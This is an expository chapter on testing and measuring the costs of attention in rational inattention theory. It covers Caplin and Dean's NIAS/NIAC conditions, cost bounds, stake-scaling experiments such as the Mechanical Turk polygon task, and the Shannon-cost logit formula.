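Caplin and Dean's main theorem is that some attention cost can explain the data if and only if the data satisfy both NIAS and NIAC.

If a person chooses her strategies to maximise gross payoff minus cost, her choices must satisfy NIAC. In any cycle of problems, her strategy for each problem must do at least as well there, after costs, as her strategy for the next one. When these inequalities are added up, each strategy's cost appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves the NIAC inequality for her true strategies. The inequality also holds for the revealed strategies, because replacing true strategies with revealed ones leaves the left-hand side unchanged and cannot raise the right-hand side.

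To prove the other direction, Caplin and Dean build a cost from the data, using Koopmans and Beckmann's 1957 result about assigning factories to sites. If an assignment maximizes total profit, there are rents at which every factory owner, maximizing profit minus rent, would choose their assigned site. Here, decision problems replace factories and revealed attention strategies replace sites. Any reassignment of strategies to problems splits into separate cycles, so NIAC guarantees that the observed assignment has the highest total gross payoff. The rents then serve as attention costs. Strategies that never appear in the data get an infinite cost, so she never chooses them, and NIAS ensures that her final choices are best given each revealed posterior.

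The rents also make the test easy to run. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses it to infer the goals of adaptive sensors such as radars. He replaces the cycles with one unknown cost $K_n$ for each problem and looks for numbers that satisfy

$$G_m(\bar\pi_m) - K_m \;\geq\; G_m(\bar\pi_n) - K_n \quad \text{for every pair of problems } m, n.$$

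With 20 problems, more than a million groups of problems could contain an improving cycle, but there are only 380 of these inequalities. The inequalities are linear in the unknown costs, so standard software can solve them quickly.

Passing the test does not prove that attention is costly, because the fully informed employee with changing moods would also pass if the decision problems differed only in their stakes.

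Failures also need careful interpretation. Krishnamurthy stresses that the test assumes the same prior and cost in every problem, so someone who tires or improves with practice could fail while doing her best each time. Caplin and Dean guarded against this in their experiments by randomising the order of the problems. The theorem also applies to exact probabilities, which nobody observes. Participants in those experiments faced each problem 50 times, and with that many attempts a gap between 67% and 75% is smaller than its standard error. One participant's failure on the scale of the example could therefore easily be luck. Larger samples have fit the theory fairly well, and *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes choices in Dean and Neligh's 2023 laboratory experiments as broadly consistent with it.

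### From a test to a range of costs

When the data pass, the same inequalities put limits on the cost. Suppose the person in Caplin and Dean's example had been right 3/4 of the time in problem A and 2/3 of the time in problem B. In problem A she took the extra accuracy for a gain of 1.25, so it cost her at most 1.25. In problem B she passed up a gain of 0.83, so it would have cost her at least 0.83. In general, for any two problems A and B,

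$$G_B(\bar\pi_A) - G_B(\bar\pi_B) \;\leq\; K(\bar\pi_A) - K(\bar\pi_B) \;\leq\; G_A(\bar\pi_A) - G_A(\bar\pi_B).$$

The range is 0.42 wide, which is also how much her total gross payoff would fall if she swapped the strategies. So for a pair of problems, NIAC holds exactly when this range is not empty.

So far the observer knows only the difference between two costs. If learning nothing is free and no strategy has a negative cost, the observer can also bound each cost separately. In problem A she could have earned 10 without paying attention, by always giving the answer that might pay 20. She earned 11.25, so being right 3/4 of the time cost her at most 1.25. It also cost at least 0.83, because it cost 0.83 more than another strategy, whose cost can't be negative.

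In problem B, guessing would have earned her 5 and the less accurate strategy earned her 6.67, so that strategy cost at most 1.67. The observer can set a tighter limit by using both problems. The less accurate strategy cost at least 0.83 less than the more accurate one, which cost at most 1.25, so it cost at most 0.42.

Longer chains of comparisons can tighten the limits in the same way. Number the problems in a chain from 1 to $J$. Adding up the upper bounds for neighbouring problems gives

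$$K(\bar\pi_1) - K(\bar\pi_J) \;\leq\; \sum_{n=1}^{J-1}\big[\,G_n(\bar\pi_n) - G_n(\bar\pi_{n+1})\,\big],$$

and going through the chain backwards gives a lower bound. The observer tries every chain that links the two problems and keeps the tightest bounds. Dean's version of the main proof uses chains like these to construct the cost itself.

For example, the first employee is right 75% of the time when the stakes are 110 dollars and 90% of the time when they are 220. An employer with only these two observations can conclude that the extra accuracy costs her between 110 × 0.15 = 16.5 dollars and 220 × 0.15 = 33 dollars. If the employer also sees that she is right 84% of the time when the stakes are 165 dollars, the lower bound rises to 110 × 0.09 + 165 × 0.06 = 19.8 dollars, and the upper bound falls to 165 × 0.09 + 220 × 0.06, or about 28 dollars. Her true cost difference is 23.7 dollars.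 The employer can calculate these bounds without knowing that her cost is a Shannon cost.

The bounds are tightest when two problems have nearly the same payoffs but the decision maker uses different strategies in them. Caplin and Dean note that the bounds can become arbitrarily tight if the data are rich enough and she has only a finite number of strategies.

For strategies she never uses, her choices give only a lower bound on the attention cost. Being right 90% of the time in problem A would have had a gross payoff of 13.5, but she settled for 11.25, so the extra accuracy would have cost her at least 2.25. Her choices would have been the same if it had cost 3 or been impossible.

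### What choices of this kind cannot test

Caplin and Dean prove that if any attention cost explains state-dependent choices, then so does one under which more information never costs less, choosing at random between ways of learning costs no more than their average, and learning nothing has zero cost. State-dependent choices therefore cannot contradict these three conventions, which de Oliveira and colleagues needed for menu choices.

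More information never has to cost less. Suppose she uses one strategy in a first problem and a garbling of it in a second. By Blackwell's theorem, the more informative strategy would have had at least as high a gross payoff in the second problem, so it must have cost at least as much for her not to choose it. The observer is free to choose the cost of a strategy she never uses, and can set it to the lowest cost among the observed strategies that are at least as informative. The unused strategy then has the same cost as one of those observed strategies and no higher a gross payoff, so it gives her no new reason to switch.

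Allowing random mixing is harmless because a mixture of two strategies earns the average of their gross payoffs. If its attention cost is also the average of theirs, its net payoff cannot be higher than that of the better strategy. Making inattention free only sets the zero point of the cost.

Something similar is true of ordinary shopping data. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if some utility function under which more is better can explain a finite set of purchases at different prices, then a continuous and concave one can too. So no finite list of purchases can show that a shopper's utility function isn't concave.

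Data that satisfy NIAS and NIAC can still violate slightly stronger assumptions about the cost. Suppose that more information always costs strictly more, as it does under the Shannon cost, and that the observer sees someone who is right 2/3 of the time in problem A. Her gross payoff is 10, which she could also have earned by always giving the answer that might pay 20. She would not have acquired costly information that left her no better off, so her choices fit only a cost under which this accuracy is free. Yet the data satisfy NIAS, because she is indifferent between the answers when she gives the one that pays 10, and data from a single problem cannot violate NIAC.

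If attention costs belong to a narrower class, choices must meet stricter conditions than NIAC. For posterior-separable costs, Denti (2022) proposed *no improving posterior cycles*, which requires that the decision maker cannot gain by moving individual posteriors between problems, even if she leaves the rest of each strategy in place. *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition* (2023) strengthens the condition again for costs that depend only on the average value of the state under each posterior. An observer can therefore reject a particular form of attention cost even when the data pass the general test.

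### Learning in steps

In the model, the person chooses an attention strategy all at once, but most people don't read insurance documents that way. The employee might start with the summary page and go on to the full documents only if the summary leaves her unsure. Caplin and Dean prove that NIAS and NIAC are still necessary and sufficient when people learn in steps like this, if the observer sees only the final choices.

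The reason is that any plan for learning in steps leads to a set of final posteriors at some average cost. If the summary takes 5 dollars' worth of effort, the full documents take another 20, and she needs the full documents half the time, the plan costs her 15 dollars on average. If several plans lead to the same final posteriors with the same probabilities, she will use the cheapest, and the observer can treat its average cost as the cost of a single attention strategy. Choosing the best plan is then the same as choosing the best strategy at those costs.

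This argument allows the cost of each step to depend on what she has already learned, and even on how tired she is from earlier steps. It assumes that the costs of the steps add up and that she does not mind waiting for her payoff. Because the argument is so general, the observer learns very little about how she gets her information. Someone who searches through options one at a time, someone who can get only certain kinds of signal, and someone who plans everything in advance can all pass the same test. To tell them apart, the observer would need other records, such as how long each person took or which pages they opened.

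### When effort changes what the payoff is worth

All of this assumes that the attention cost is subtracted from utility. Dean warns his students that this is restrictive, and cites *Costly information acquisition* (Chambers, Liu and Rehbeck, 2020), which develops tests for costs that aren't subtracted. In one case the cost multiplies the payoff, which can happen when learning takes an unknown amount of time and a later payoff is worth less. For example, an employee who spends an extra month comparing plans may lose a month of cover under whichever plan she picks.

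A cost like this can explain choices that no subtracted cost can. In the data that failed NIAC, the person is right 2/3 of the time in problem A and 3/4 of the time in problem B. Suppose that problem A also pays her 100 whatever she answers. A subtracted cost still cannot explain her choices, because the 100 adds the same amount to her total before and after a swap. But her choices make sense if the more accurate strategy takes longer and the delay makes every payoff worth 5% less to her. In problem A the delay also reduces the value of the 100, so she would get 0.95 × 111.25, or about 105.7, from the more accurate strategy and 110 from the less accurate one, and she chooses the less accurate one. In problem B she would get 0.95 × 7.5, or about 7.1, from the more accurate strategy and 6.67 from the other, so she chooses the more accurate one.

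An observer who relied on NIAC would wrongly conclude that she was not choosing her attention sensibly. It is hard to know how often this happens outside the laboratory. In a short task with payment at the end of the session, a few more seconds of counting barely delay the reward, so subtracting the cost seems reasonable. Subtracting the cost is less convincing for someone choosing a medical treatment, where the time spent learning about the options may affect how well the treatment works.

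Revealed posteriors are unaffected, because calculating them doesn't involve the cost. NIAS also still holds as long as she prefers a higher gross payoff once she has her information, because she has already made the effort and still wants the best option given what she knows.

Costly attention cannot explain every pattern of choices, even if its cost is not subtracted from the payoff. Suppose a person uses a less accurate strategy in one problem when a more accurate one is available. She should not then switch to the more accurate strategy in a problem where its gross payoff is lower than before and the less accurate strategy's gross payoff is higher. This restriction is much weaker than NIAC, and the person in the example satisfies it.

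The numerical bounds do not hold. For someone who dislikes the delay, the cost of the more accurate strategy is about 0.4 in problem B and about 5.6 in problem A, so the observer has no single attention cost to measure.

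## Measuring the cost of attention by varying the stakes

The bounds on the first employee's attention cost tightened when her employer saw her choose at a third level of stakes. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018) show in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* that if an observer could see how well she chooses at every level of stakes, starting from zero, the upper and lower bounds would meet and give the exact cost of each strategy she uses. The observer must still know the state and her utilities, but not the form of the cost.

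### From a supply curve to a cost

The method multiplies all the payoffs in a single decision problem by the same factor, $\pi$. (In this section $\pi$ is a number, not an attention strategy.) An experimenter can do this with a lottery in which the person's choice counts with probability $\pi$ and she otherwise gets nothing. A factory manager does much the same by inspecting a random share of each worker's output and paying a bonus only for the good items in that share.

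Raising $\pi$ increases her expected utility both because each good choice is worth more and because the higher stakes lead her to choose better. Only the second effect comes from attention, so the observer removes the first by dividing her expected utility by $\pi$. The result, $\bar U(\pi)$, is the gross payoff her strategy would have earned in the original problem. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, $\bar U(\pi)$ is her accuracy.

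Caplin and colleagues plot $\bar U(\pi)$ against $\pi$ and treat the graph as a supply curve, with the factor $\pi$ as the price and $\bar U(\pi)$ as the output. A competitive firm expands its output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. Its supply curve therefore shows its marginal cost at each level of output, and an economist can add these up to get the total cost.

Let $\bar K(u)$ be the lowest attention cost at which she can reach a gross payoff of $u$ in the original problem. At scale $\pi$ she chooses $u$ to maximise $\pi u - \bar K(u)$. If $\bar K$ is smooth and convex, the best choice satisfies the first-order condition

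$$\bar K'(\bar U(\pi)) = \pi.$$

So when the scale is $t$, a little more gross payoff costs her $t$ per unit. As the scale rises from 0 to $\pi$, her gross payoff rises at the rate $\bar U'(t)$, and her cost rises at the rate $t\,\bar U'(t)$. If whatever attention she pays at zero stakes is free, her total cost is

$$\bar K(\bar U(\pi)) = \int_0^\pi t\,\bar U'(t)\,dt = \pi\,\bar U(\pi) - \int_0^\pi \bar U(t)\,dt,$$

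where the last step is integration by parts. On the graph, $\pi\,\bar U(\pi)$ is the area of a rectangle with its top right corner on the curve. The part of the rectangle above the curve is her attention cost, and the part below is her net payoff, which corresponds to the firm's profit.

The formula also holds when the cost is not smooth. Suppose the scale rises slightly from $\pi$. If she kept her old strategy, she would gain $\bar U(\pi)$ times the increase. Adjusting the strategy adds almost nothing to this gain, because the old strategy was already the best one at $\pi$. Her net payoff therefore grows at the rate $\bar U(\pi)$, starting from zero, so it equals the area under the curve. Her cost is the gross payoff minus this net payoff.

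For example, suppose two states are equally likely, a right answer is worth 1, and the observer finds that her accuracy follows the logistic curve $\bar U(\pi) = e^\pi/(1+e^\pi)$. At $\pi = 2$ her accuracy is 0.881 and her gross payoff is 2 × 0.881 = 1.762. The area under the curve from 0 to 2 is $\ln(1+e^2) - \ln 2$, or 1.434, so her attention cost is 0.328. The Shannon cost with $\lambda = 1$ is the same, because the prior has entropy 0.693 and a posterior of 0.881 has entropy 0.365, a difference of 0.328. These numbers also describe the first employee, who pays 100 dollars per nat, when the better plan is worth 200 dollars more than the other. Reading to 88% accuracy then costs her 32.8 dollars.

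Observing accuracy at only one level of stakes would not have been enough to measure this cost. Someone who was right 88.1% of the time however little was at stake would have the same gross payoff at $\pi = 2$. But her attention cost would be zero, so her net payoff would be 1.762 instead of 1.434. If learning became free, she would gain only 0.238, compared with 0.566 for the person with the logistic curve.

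### Bounds from a few stake levels

No observer sees choices at every level of stakes. Suppose the observer has only the levels $\pi_1 < \pi_2 < \dots$, and write $\bar U_m$ for the gross payoff at $\pi_m$ and $\bar U_0$ for the payoff from guessing. Each improvement from $\bar U_{m-1}$ to $\bar U_m$ was not worth its cost to her at the lower scale but was worth it at the higher one. It therefore cost her at least $\pi_{m-1}$ and at most $\pi_m$ per unit of gross payoff. Adding up the improvements gives

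$$\sum_{m=2}^{k} \pi_{m-1}\big(\bar U_m - \bar U_{m-1}\big) \;\leq\; \bar K(\bar U_k) \;\leq\; \sum_{m=1}^{k} \pi_m\big(\bar U_m - \bar U_{m-1}\big).$$

These are the chains of comparisons from the previous section, applied to problems that differ only in scale. With the logistic curve, an observer who sees her accuracy at $\pi = 1$ (73.1%) and $\pi = 2$ (88.1%) can conclude that her strategy at $\pi = 2$ costs between 0.15 and 0.53. Adding observations at 0.5 and 1.5 narrows the range to between 0.24 and 0.43, which contains the true value of 0.328.

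The alternative is to assume a shape for the curve and fit it to the few points available. This gives a single number, which depends on the assumed shape, especially beyond the highest stakes in the data. In the family of costs studied in *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021), a person stops making mistakes once the stakes pass a certain level if one parameter is more than 1. If it is 1 or less, she always makes some mistakes, however much is at stake.

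### Counting polygons for a chance at ten dollars

Caplin and colleagues tried the method on 814 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw 40 screens of 24 shapes and had to decide whether each screen had more seven-sided or more nine-sided shapes. The other shapes were decoys with eight or ten sides. The number of decoys varied, so workers couldn't find the answer by counting only the seven-sided shapes. Each worker saw one of four versions of the task. The numbers of seven-sided and nine-sided shapes differed by one in the hardest version, and by two, three or six in the others.

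A right answer earned 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 points, and the screen showed how many. Someone who answered everything correctly would score 200, and someone who guessed would score 100 on average. The percentage chance of winning ten dollars was the score minus 100, so guessing earned very little on average and each further point added one percentage point. This doesn't match the theory perfectly, because an extra point is worth nothing to someone who ends up below 100. To make an online lottery believable, the experimenters had each worker stop their computer's clock and used the last two digits of the milliseconds as the draw. 313 people won, close to the 321 expected from the workers' scores.

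Many workers hardly tried, and 95 of them clicked through all 40 screens in less than a minute. Caplin and colleagues therefore excluded everyone who took less than five minutes and based their main results on the remaining 402 workers.

These 402 workers passed the tests for costly attention. NIAS requires only that their answers point towards the true state, and they did so in all 24 combinations of difficulty and positive stakes, at the 1% significance level. NIAC requires that accuracy never fall as the stakes rise. It fell in three of the 24 comparisons between neighbouring stake levels, by at most 1.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Among the workers who took less than five minutes, accuracy fell in ten.

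Caplin and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve for each version and read the costs off it. They compared the versions at the point on each curve where the gross payoff was 20% of the utility of the ten-dollar prize.

| Difference between the two kinds of shape | Points for a right answer | Accuracy | Attention cost (% of the prize's utility) | Net payoff (% of the prize's utility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
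| 1 | 26.4 | 75.7% | 1.09 | 18.91 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 82.3% | 1.08 | 18.92 |
| 3 | 23.7 | 84.4% | 0.92 | 19.08 |
| 6 | 21.8 | 91.8% | 0.77 | 19.23 |

Studying one screen cost the workers about as much as giving up a 1% chance of winning ten dollars. The harder versions cost more, even though the workers were less accurate on them.

The bounds give a rough check that does not depend on the fitted curve. In the easiest version, accuracy rose by 12.3 percentage points when the reward went from zero to one point, and by another 7.1 percentage points as the reward rose to 16. Taken at face value, the bounds put the total cost of these improvements between 0.42% and 0.96% of the prize's utility, and the fitted curve puts it at about 0.59%.

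The experiment also connects the method to the curves of accuracy against task difficulty that psychologists have plotted since Weber, usually without paying for right answers. In the polygon data, higher stakes raised the whole curve, and a larger reward could offset greater difficulty. Workers were right about 75% of the time in the easiest version for no reward, but needed a reward of about 22 points to do as well in the hardest. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) derives such curves from costly information instead of assuming their shape, and predicts that higher stakes make them steeper near the point where a person switches from one answer to the other.

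If the recovered costs measure something real, they should be related to observable effort. Across the combinations of difficulty and stakes, median response time had a correlation of 0.88 with recovered cost and 0.56 with accuracy. With mean response time, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.44. The weaker correlation for accuracy makes sense, because people can be accurate on an easy screen without spending long on it. But recovered cost rises with the stakes by construction, and people also take longer when more is at stake, so some of the correlation would appear even if the method got the size of the costs wrong.

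### Dropped workers, pooled answers and unpaid effort

The five-minute cutoff removed half the sample based on how long people spent on the task, which the theory is meant to explain. A person who finds counting polygons very costly should click through quickly. Caplin and colleagues accept this, and suggest that doing better than guessing was prohibitively costly for some of the workers they excluded. The costs in the table therefore describe people who were willing to make an effort. But not all the excluded workers were guessing. Their accuracy was indistinguishable from chance at any single stake level, but it was about 55% over all their answers, which is significantly better than chance.

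Caplin and colleagues repeated the analysis with cutoffs of one, two and twelve minutes, and each time found that accuracy rose with the stakes and was higher in easier versions. The estimated cost of attention varied more with the cutoff. In the hardest version, their estimates imply that workers needed a reward of about 14 points to reach 65% accuracy with the one-minute cutoff, 2 points with the five-minute cutoff, and less than half a point with the twelve-minute cutoff.

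The test results also depend on who is in the sample. Caplin, Martin and colleagues used the polygon data in their 2025 test of fixed attention limits, and the accuracies they report are close to what pooling all 814 workers would give. Accuracy fell from 69% for a reward of 16 points to 68% for 32 points. Taken literally, this violates NIAC, but the fall is small enough to be due to chance.

Pooling is a separate problem. Each worker answered only two to eight questions at each stake level, too few to draw a curve for one person, so Caplin and colleagues combined the answers of everyone who saw the same version. They kept the sessions short to avoid tiring people, and found no trend in accuracy over the 40 screens. (The 402 did get faster at the same accuracy, which suggests that their costs fell with practice, whereas the method assumes that costs stay the same.)

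The average curve from pooled answers still gives the average cost at any given level of stakes, because in the recovery formula each person's cost is a sum of terms proportional to her own $\bar U$. But that curve may not describe any individual. If every worker either guesses or counts perfectly, and they differ only in how large a reward makes them start counting, the average curve will rise smoothly although each person's curve has a single jump. Pooled answers can also pass NIAC when some individuals' answers would fail it.

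The most serious difficulty is that people make an effort even when they earn nothing for it. When a right answer earned nothing, the 402 workers were still right about 59% of the time in the hardest version and 75% in the easiest. The recovery formula assigns no attention cost to this accuracy, which is reasonable if it comes from habit or a quick glance, as Caplin and colleagues interpret it. They included the unpaid screens because they regard performance without incentives as a property of the task worth measuring. But they also found that people spent a good deal of time on those screens, and they had chosen Mechanical Turk partly because its workers could be earning money elsewhere.

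People may simply like being right. Musslick, Cohen and Shenhav (2018), in *Estimating the costs of cognitive control from task performance*, include this motive in a similar method from psychology. If a right answer is worth $b$ to someone apart from any reward, her true incentive at scale $\pi$ is $\pi + b$, and so is her marginal cost. The recovery formula then understates the cost of improving on her unpaid accuracy by

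$$b\,\big[\bar U(\pi) - \bar U(0)\big],$$

and leaves out the cost of the unpaid accuracy altogether. In the easiest polygon task, accuracy rose from 75% without a reward to 92% with a reward of 21.8 points. If being right was worth as much to the workers as five points, the first error alone is 5 × 0.17, or about 0.84% of the prize's utility, which would more than double the cost of 0.77% in the table.

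Musslick and colleagues tested how much such errors matter using simulated people, whose true costs they knew. When they used the right values for everything else, they recovered the costs almost perfectly. With wrong values, they sometimes ranked two people's costs in the wrong order. They varied how much the simulated people enjoyed being right, how much they cared about money, and how well they could do the task without effort. Differences in how well people could do the task without effort distorted the estimates most, and differences in how much they enjoyed being right distorted them least.

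The last problem is less serious for Caplin and colleagues, because they measure the cost of accuracy rather than the cost of mental effort. If two people reach 90% accuracy at the same cost, Caplin and colleagues don't need to know whether one is more skilled and the other minds effort less. A psychologist who wants to know how unpleasant a person finds concentrating does need to know this. Musslick and colleagues suggest training everybody on the task first, so that they differ less in skill, and measuring their sensitivity to rewards separately.

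### One person's curve at a time

Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, avoid pooling by asking each person many more questions. Their method for recovering costs covers only guessing tasks, in which all states are equally likely and any right answer earns the same reward. There, the performance curve plots accuracy against the reward, and they recover the cost by inverting and integrating this curve, which amounts to the area calculation above. Caplin and colleagues extended this to any decision problem by scaling all the payoffs together and using gross payoff in place of accuracy.

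In the experiment, 81 people in a laboratory at Columbia University judged whether a screen showed 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots. Each person did this 100 times with no time limit. The reward changed each time, ranging from a 1% to a 100% chance of winning a prize of ten or twenty dollars. Offering five possible answers instead of two makes it easier to tell cost functions apart, because with two answers several cost functions predict curves of nearly the same shape.

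Dewan and Neligh could not reject the hypothesis of costly attention for 70 of the 81 people. Of these, only 42 clearly became more accurate as the reward rose. The other 28 may have had costs that were too high or too low for the rewards to make a difference, so we can learn little from their curves about what attention cost them.

Dewan and Neligh then found the cost function that best fitted each of the 42 people. For 19, it was the Shannon cost. For ten, it was a fixed cost, where a person either settles for what she can see without effort or makes a set amount of effort to do much better. For seven, it was a generalisation of the Shannon cost based on *Tsallis entropy*, which has an extra parameter for the shape of the curve. The remaining six best fitted a model in which people receive signals with normally distributed errors and can make them more precise with more effort.

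When effort has a fixed cost, the recovery formula gives the cost of the accuracy a person chooses, but her choices put only a lower bound on the cost of an accuracy she never chooses. Suppose she is right 30% of the time without effort, and can raise this to 80% at a cost of 30 points. The extra accuracy is worth half the reward, so she makes the effort only if the reward is more than 60 points. At a reward of 100 points, her gross payoff is 80 and the area under her curve is 0.3 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 50, so the formula gives the correct cost, 80 − 50 = 30. But she never chooses an accuracy of 50% at any reward. That accuracy must cost at least 12 points, since otherwise she would have chosen it when the reward was 60, but an observer can't tell whether it would cost 12 points or 29.

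An employer who assumes a smooth curve could badly misjudge such a person. Her work would improve greatly if her reward rose from 55 to 65 points, but not at all if it rose from 20 to 50. It is hard to tell how common such people are. Dewan and Neligh could not rule out a jump in the curves of 29 of the 42 people, but their test assumes a jump unless there is evidence against one. With only one right or wrong answer at each reward, a steep, smooth curve can look much like a jump.

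### Cost as a share of what is at stake

Both methods measure the cost of attention in units of a utility that the observer fixes beforehand and that the methods do not measure. In the polygon experiment, this was the utility of winning ten dollars.

Scaling the stakes cannot distinguish the two employees from the first section, whose stakes and unit costs differ by a factor of ten. Suppose their employer announces that each employee's choice will take effect only with probability $\pi$, and that otherwise her plan will be picked at random. At $\pi = 0.5$, both employees choose the better plan 63% of the time, and they are equally accurate at every other value of $\pi$ too. From the full curve of accuracy against $\pi$, the employer could work out that, at full stakes, studying the documents costs each of them 12% of the difference in value between the plans. That is 13 dollars for one and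 131 for the other, but the employer couldn't tell which is which. Adding a known sum of money to the value of the better plan would distinguish them, as long as the employer knew which plan was better for each.

Often the observer does not know even that. Caplin and colleagues mention research on why low-income parents seem to give less weight to academic results when they choose schools. These parents may care more about a short journey, or they may find academic quality harder to judge than distance. When researchers gave parents the test scores, significantly more of them chose higher-scoring schools, so difficulty judging academic quality was at least part of the reason. But to draw a curve like those above, an observer would have to judge whether each parent chose correctly, and a nearby school with poor results is a mistake only for parents who would have accepted a longer journey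 for better results.

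## Recovering utilities when the form of the cost is assumed

An observer who does not know which school would suit a family can still learn something about what the parents want by assuming a form for their attention cost. Under a given cost, each set of utilities leads to particular choices in each state, so the observer looks for utilities that would produce the choices in the data. The observer still needs state-dependent data, but no longer has to know in advance which choices are mistakes.

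### From the Shannon cost to choice probabilities

Most of this work relies on the modified logit formula given earlier, which Matějka and McKay derived in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. They first simplify the chooser's problem by showing that she needs only one signal per option, so choosing an attention strategy amounts to choosing $P_i(\omega)$, the probability that she picks option $i$ in state $\omega$. Mutual information is symmetric, so her cost depends on how much her choice varies with the state. It equals $\lambda$ times the difference between the entropy of her base rates and the average entropy of her choice probabilities across states.

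Suppose that in state $\omega$ she shifts a little probability from option $j$ to option $i$. Her gross payoff changes in proportion to $v_i(\omega) - v_j(\omega)$, and her attention cost changes in proportion to

$$\lambda\left[\ln\frac{P_i(\omega)}{P_i} - \ln\frac{P_j(\omega)}{P_j}\right].$$

If her strategy is the best one, the two changes must be equal, or she could gain by shifting probability one way or the other. So $v_i(\omega) - \lambda \ln\big(P_i(\omega)/P_i\big)$ is the same for every option she picks, which makes $P_i(\omega)$ proportional to $P_i\,e^{v_i(\omega)/\lambda}$. Her choice probabilities in each state must add up to one, so

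$$P_i(\omega) = \frac{P_i\, e^{v_i(\omega)/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j\, e^{v_j(\omega)/\lambda}}.$$

### Where the base rates come from

The base rates are part of her strategy, and they depend on her prior, her utilities and $\lambda$. They also have to equal the average of her choice probabilities over the states. Putting the formula into that average and dividing by $P_i$ gives a condition for every option she picks:

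$$\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,\frac{e^{v_i(\omega)/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j\, e^{v_j(\omega)/\lambda}} = 1.$$

These equations have no general closed-form solution, but a computer can solve them with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from information theory. The algorithm starts from a guess at the base rates, uses the formula to find the choice probabilities in each state, averages these to get new base rates, and repeats. For the first employee, when plan A is better in 70% of years, an initial guess of 50% for the base rate of plan A rises to 60%, 67% and 72% in the first three rounds and settles at 90%.

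### Turning the formula around

An observer with enough data can skip this calculation and count how often she picks each option. Taking the ratio of the formula for two options, and then logarithms, gives their utility difference:

$$v_i(\omega) - v_j(\omega) = \lambda\left[\ln\frac{P_i(\omega)}{P_j(\omega)} - \ln\frac{P_i}{P_j}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the log odds of her choice in that state, which ordinary logit would treat as the whole utility difference. The second is the log odds of the base rates.

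Suppose that plan A is better in 42.5% of years, plan B is better in 20%, and the plans are equally good in the rest. An employee picks A 80% of the time, both overall and in the years when the plans are equally good. For those years, ordinary logit gives A an advantage of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The inattention formula subtracts the log odds of her overall choice rates, which are also ln 4, and gives zero. She favours A in those years only because A is better more often than B and she has not fully learned that the plans are equally good.

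The table shows the advantage of plan A in all three states, in units of $\lambda$.

| Better plan | How often she picks A | Advantage of A, ordinary logit | Advantage of A, inattention formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| Neither | 80% | 1.39 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0 | −1.39 |

Ordinary logit correctly estimates how plan A's advantage differs between states, but overstates that advantage by 1.39 in every state. If B became the better plan in most years, an inattentive employee who learned of the change would start to favour B. A researcher who had explained the extra 1.39 as a fixed liking for A, perhaps because the insurer is familiar, would wrongly expect it to persist.

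The two methods agree if the base rates are equal. Matějka and McKay show that the rates are equal whenever the chooser cannot tell the options apart before she pays attention, whatever else she believes about them.

The base rates in the formula are averages under the chooser's prior, given what she already knows. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, point out that people usually know some features of their options from the start, such as the price. If the employee knows that plan A costs more this year, her base rates differ from last year's, and an observer who pools the two years will subtract the wrong numbers.

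A mistaken prior causes a similar error. Suppose the first employee believes that plan A is better in 70% of years, when it is actually better in 50%. She expects to pick A 90% of the time but actually picks it 86% of the time. An observer who knows that $\lambda$ is 100 dollars and uses the 86% will conclude that A is worth 151 dollars more than B when A is better, and B is worth 69 dollars more than A when B is better. Both differences are really 110 dollars. The observer could not detect the mistake from these choices alone.

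One remedy is to find states in which two options lead to the same thing. Their utilities are then equal, so the ratio of their choice probabilities must equal the ratio of the base rates she has in mind. In an example from Matějka and McKay, two actions both lead to a mug in one state and to a pen in another. If she takes the first action three times as often as the second when both lead to a mug, she must do the same when both lead to a pen. The formula also implies that the ratio of two actions' choice probabilities stays the same when only the consequence of a third action changes. Matějka and McKay prove that if she picks at least three actions, these two conditions hold across all combinations of consequences if and only if her choices fit the formula for some set of weights and utilities. An observer can therefore check the formula, and recover the relative utilities of a mug and a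 pen, without knowing her prior or her payoffs.

### Why the unit has to come from elsewhere

The choice data give only $(v_i - v_j)/\lambda$, so an observer cannot use the formula to distinguish the two employees from the first section. But one utility difference in known units fixes the scale. If the observer knows that plan A would save the employee 139 dollars in the years when it is better, then $\lambda$ must be 100 dollars, and the observer can calculate every other utility difference in dollars. The unit can be probability points in the laboratory, or a price or wage in market data. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* uses posted wages for online tasks.

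An observer who has recovered the utilities only relative to $\lambda$ can still predict how often the employee would pick each plan if her prior changed or if one of several plans disappeared. But the observer cannot predict how she would respond to an extra 50 dollars or how much she would value clearer documents.

The formula also compares options only within a state. If illness lowers the employee's utility by the same amount under both plans, her choices will not show it. An option with the same known value in every state, such as a fixed cash payment, would allow comparisons between states, provided she sometimes picks it.

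### Options that the chooser never picks

The inverted formula is no use for an option with a base rate of zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Ordinary logit would treat such an option as infinitely bad. Under the Shannon cost, however, an option with a base rate of zero has a choice probability of zero in every state, however good it may sometimes be. (An option that she picks in some states and never in others does not fit the Shannon cost at all.)

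Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, worked out what non-choice does reveal. They prove that a strategy is optimal if and only if it follows the formula and every option $i$ on the menu satisfies

$$\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,\frac{e^{v_i(\omega)/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j\, e^{v_j(\omega)/\lambda}} \;\leq\; 1,$$

with equality for the options she picks. The left-hand side is the factor by which the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm multiplies an option's base rate in each round. If it stays below one, the base rate shrinks towards zero.

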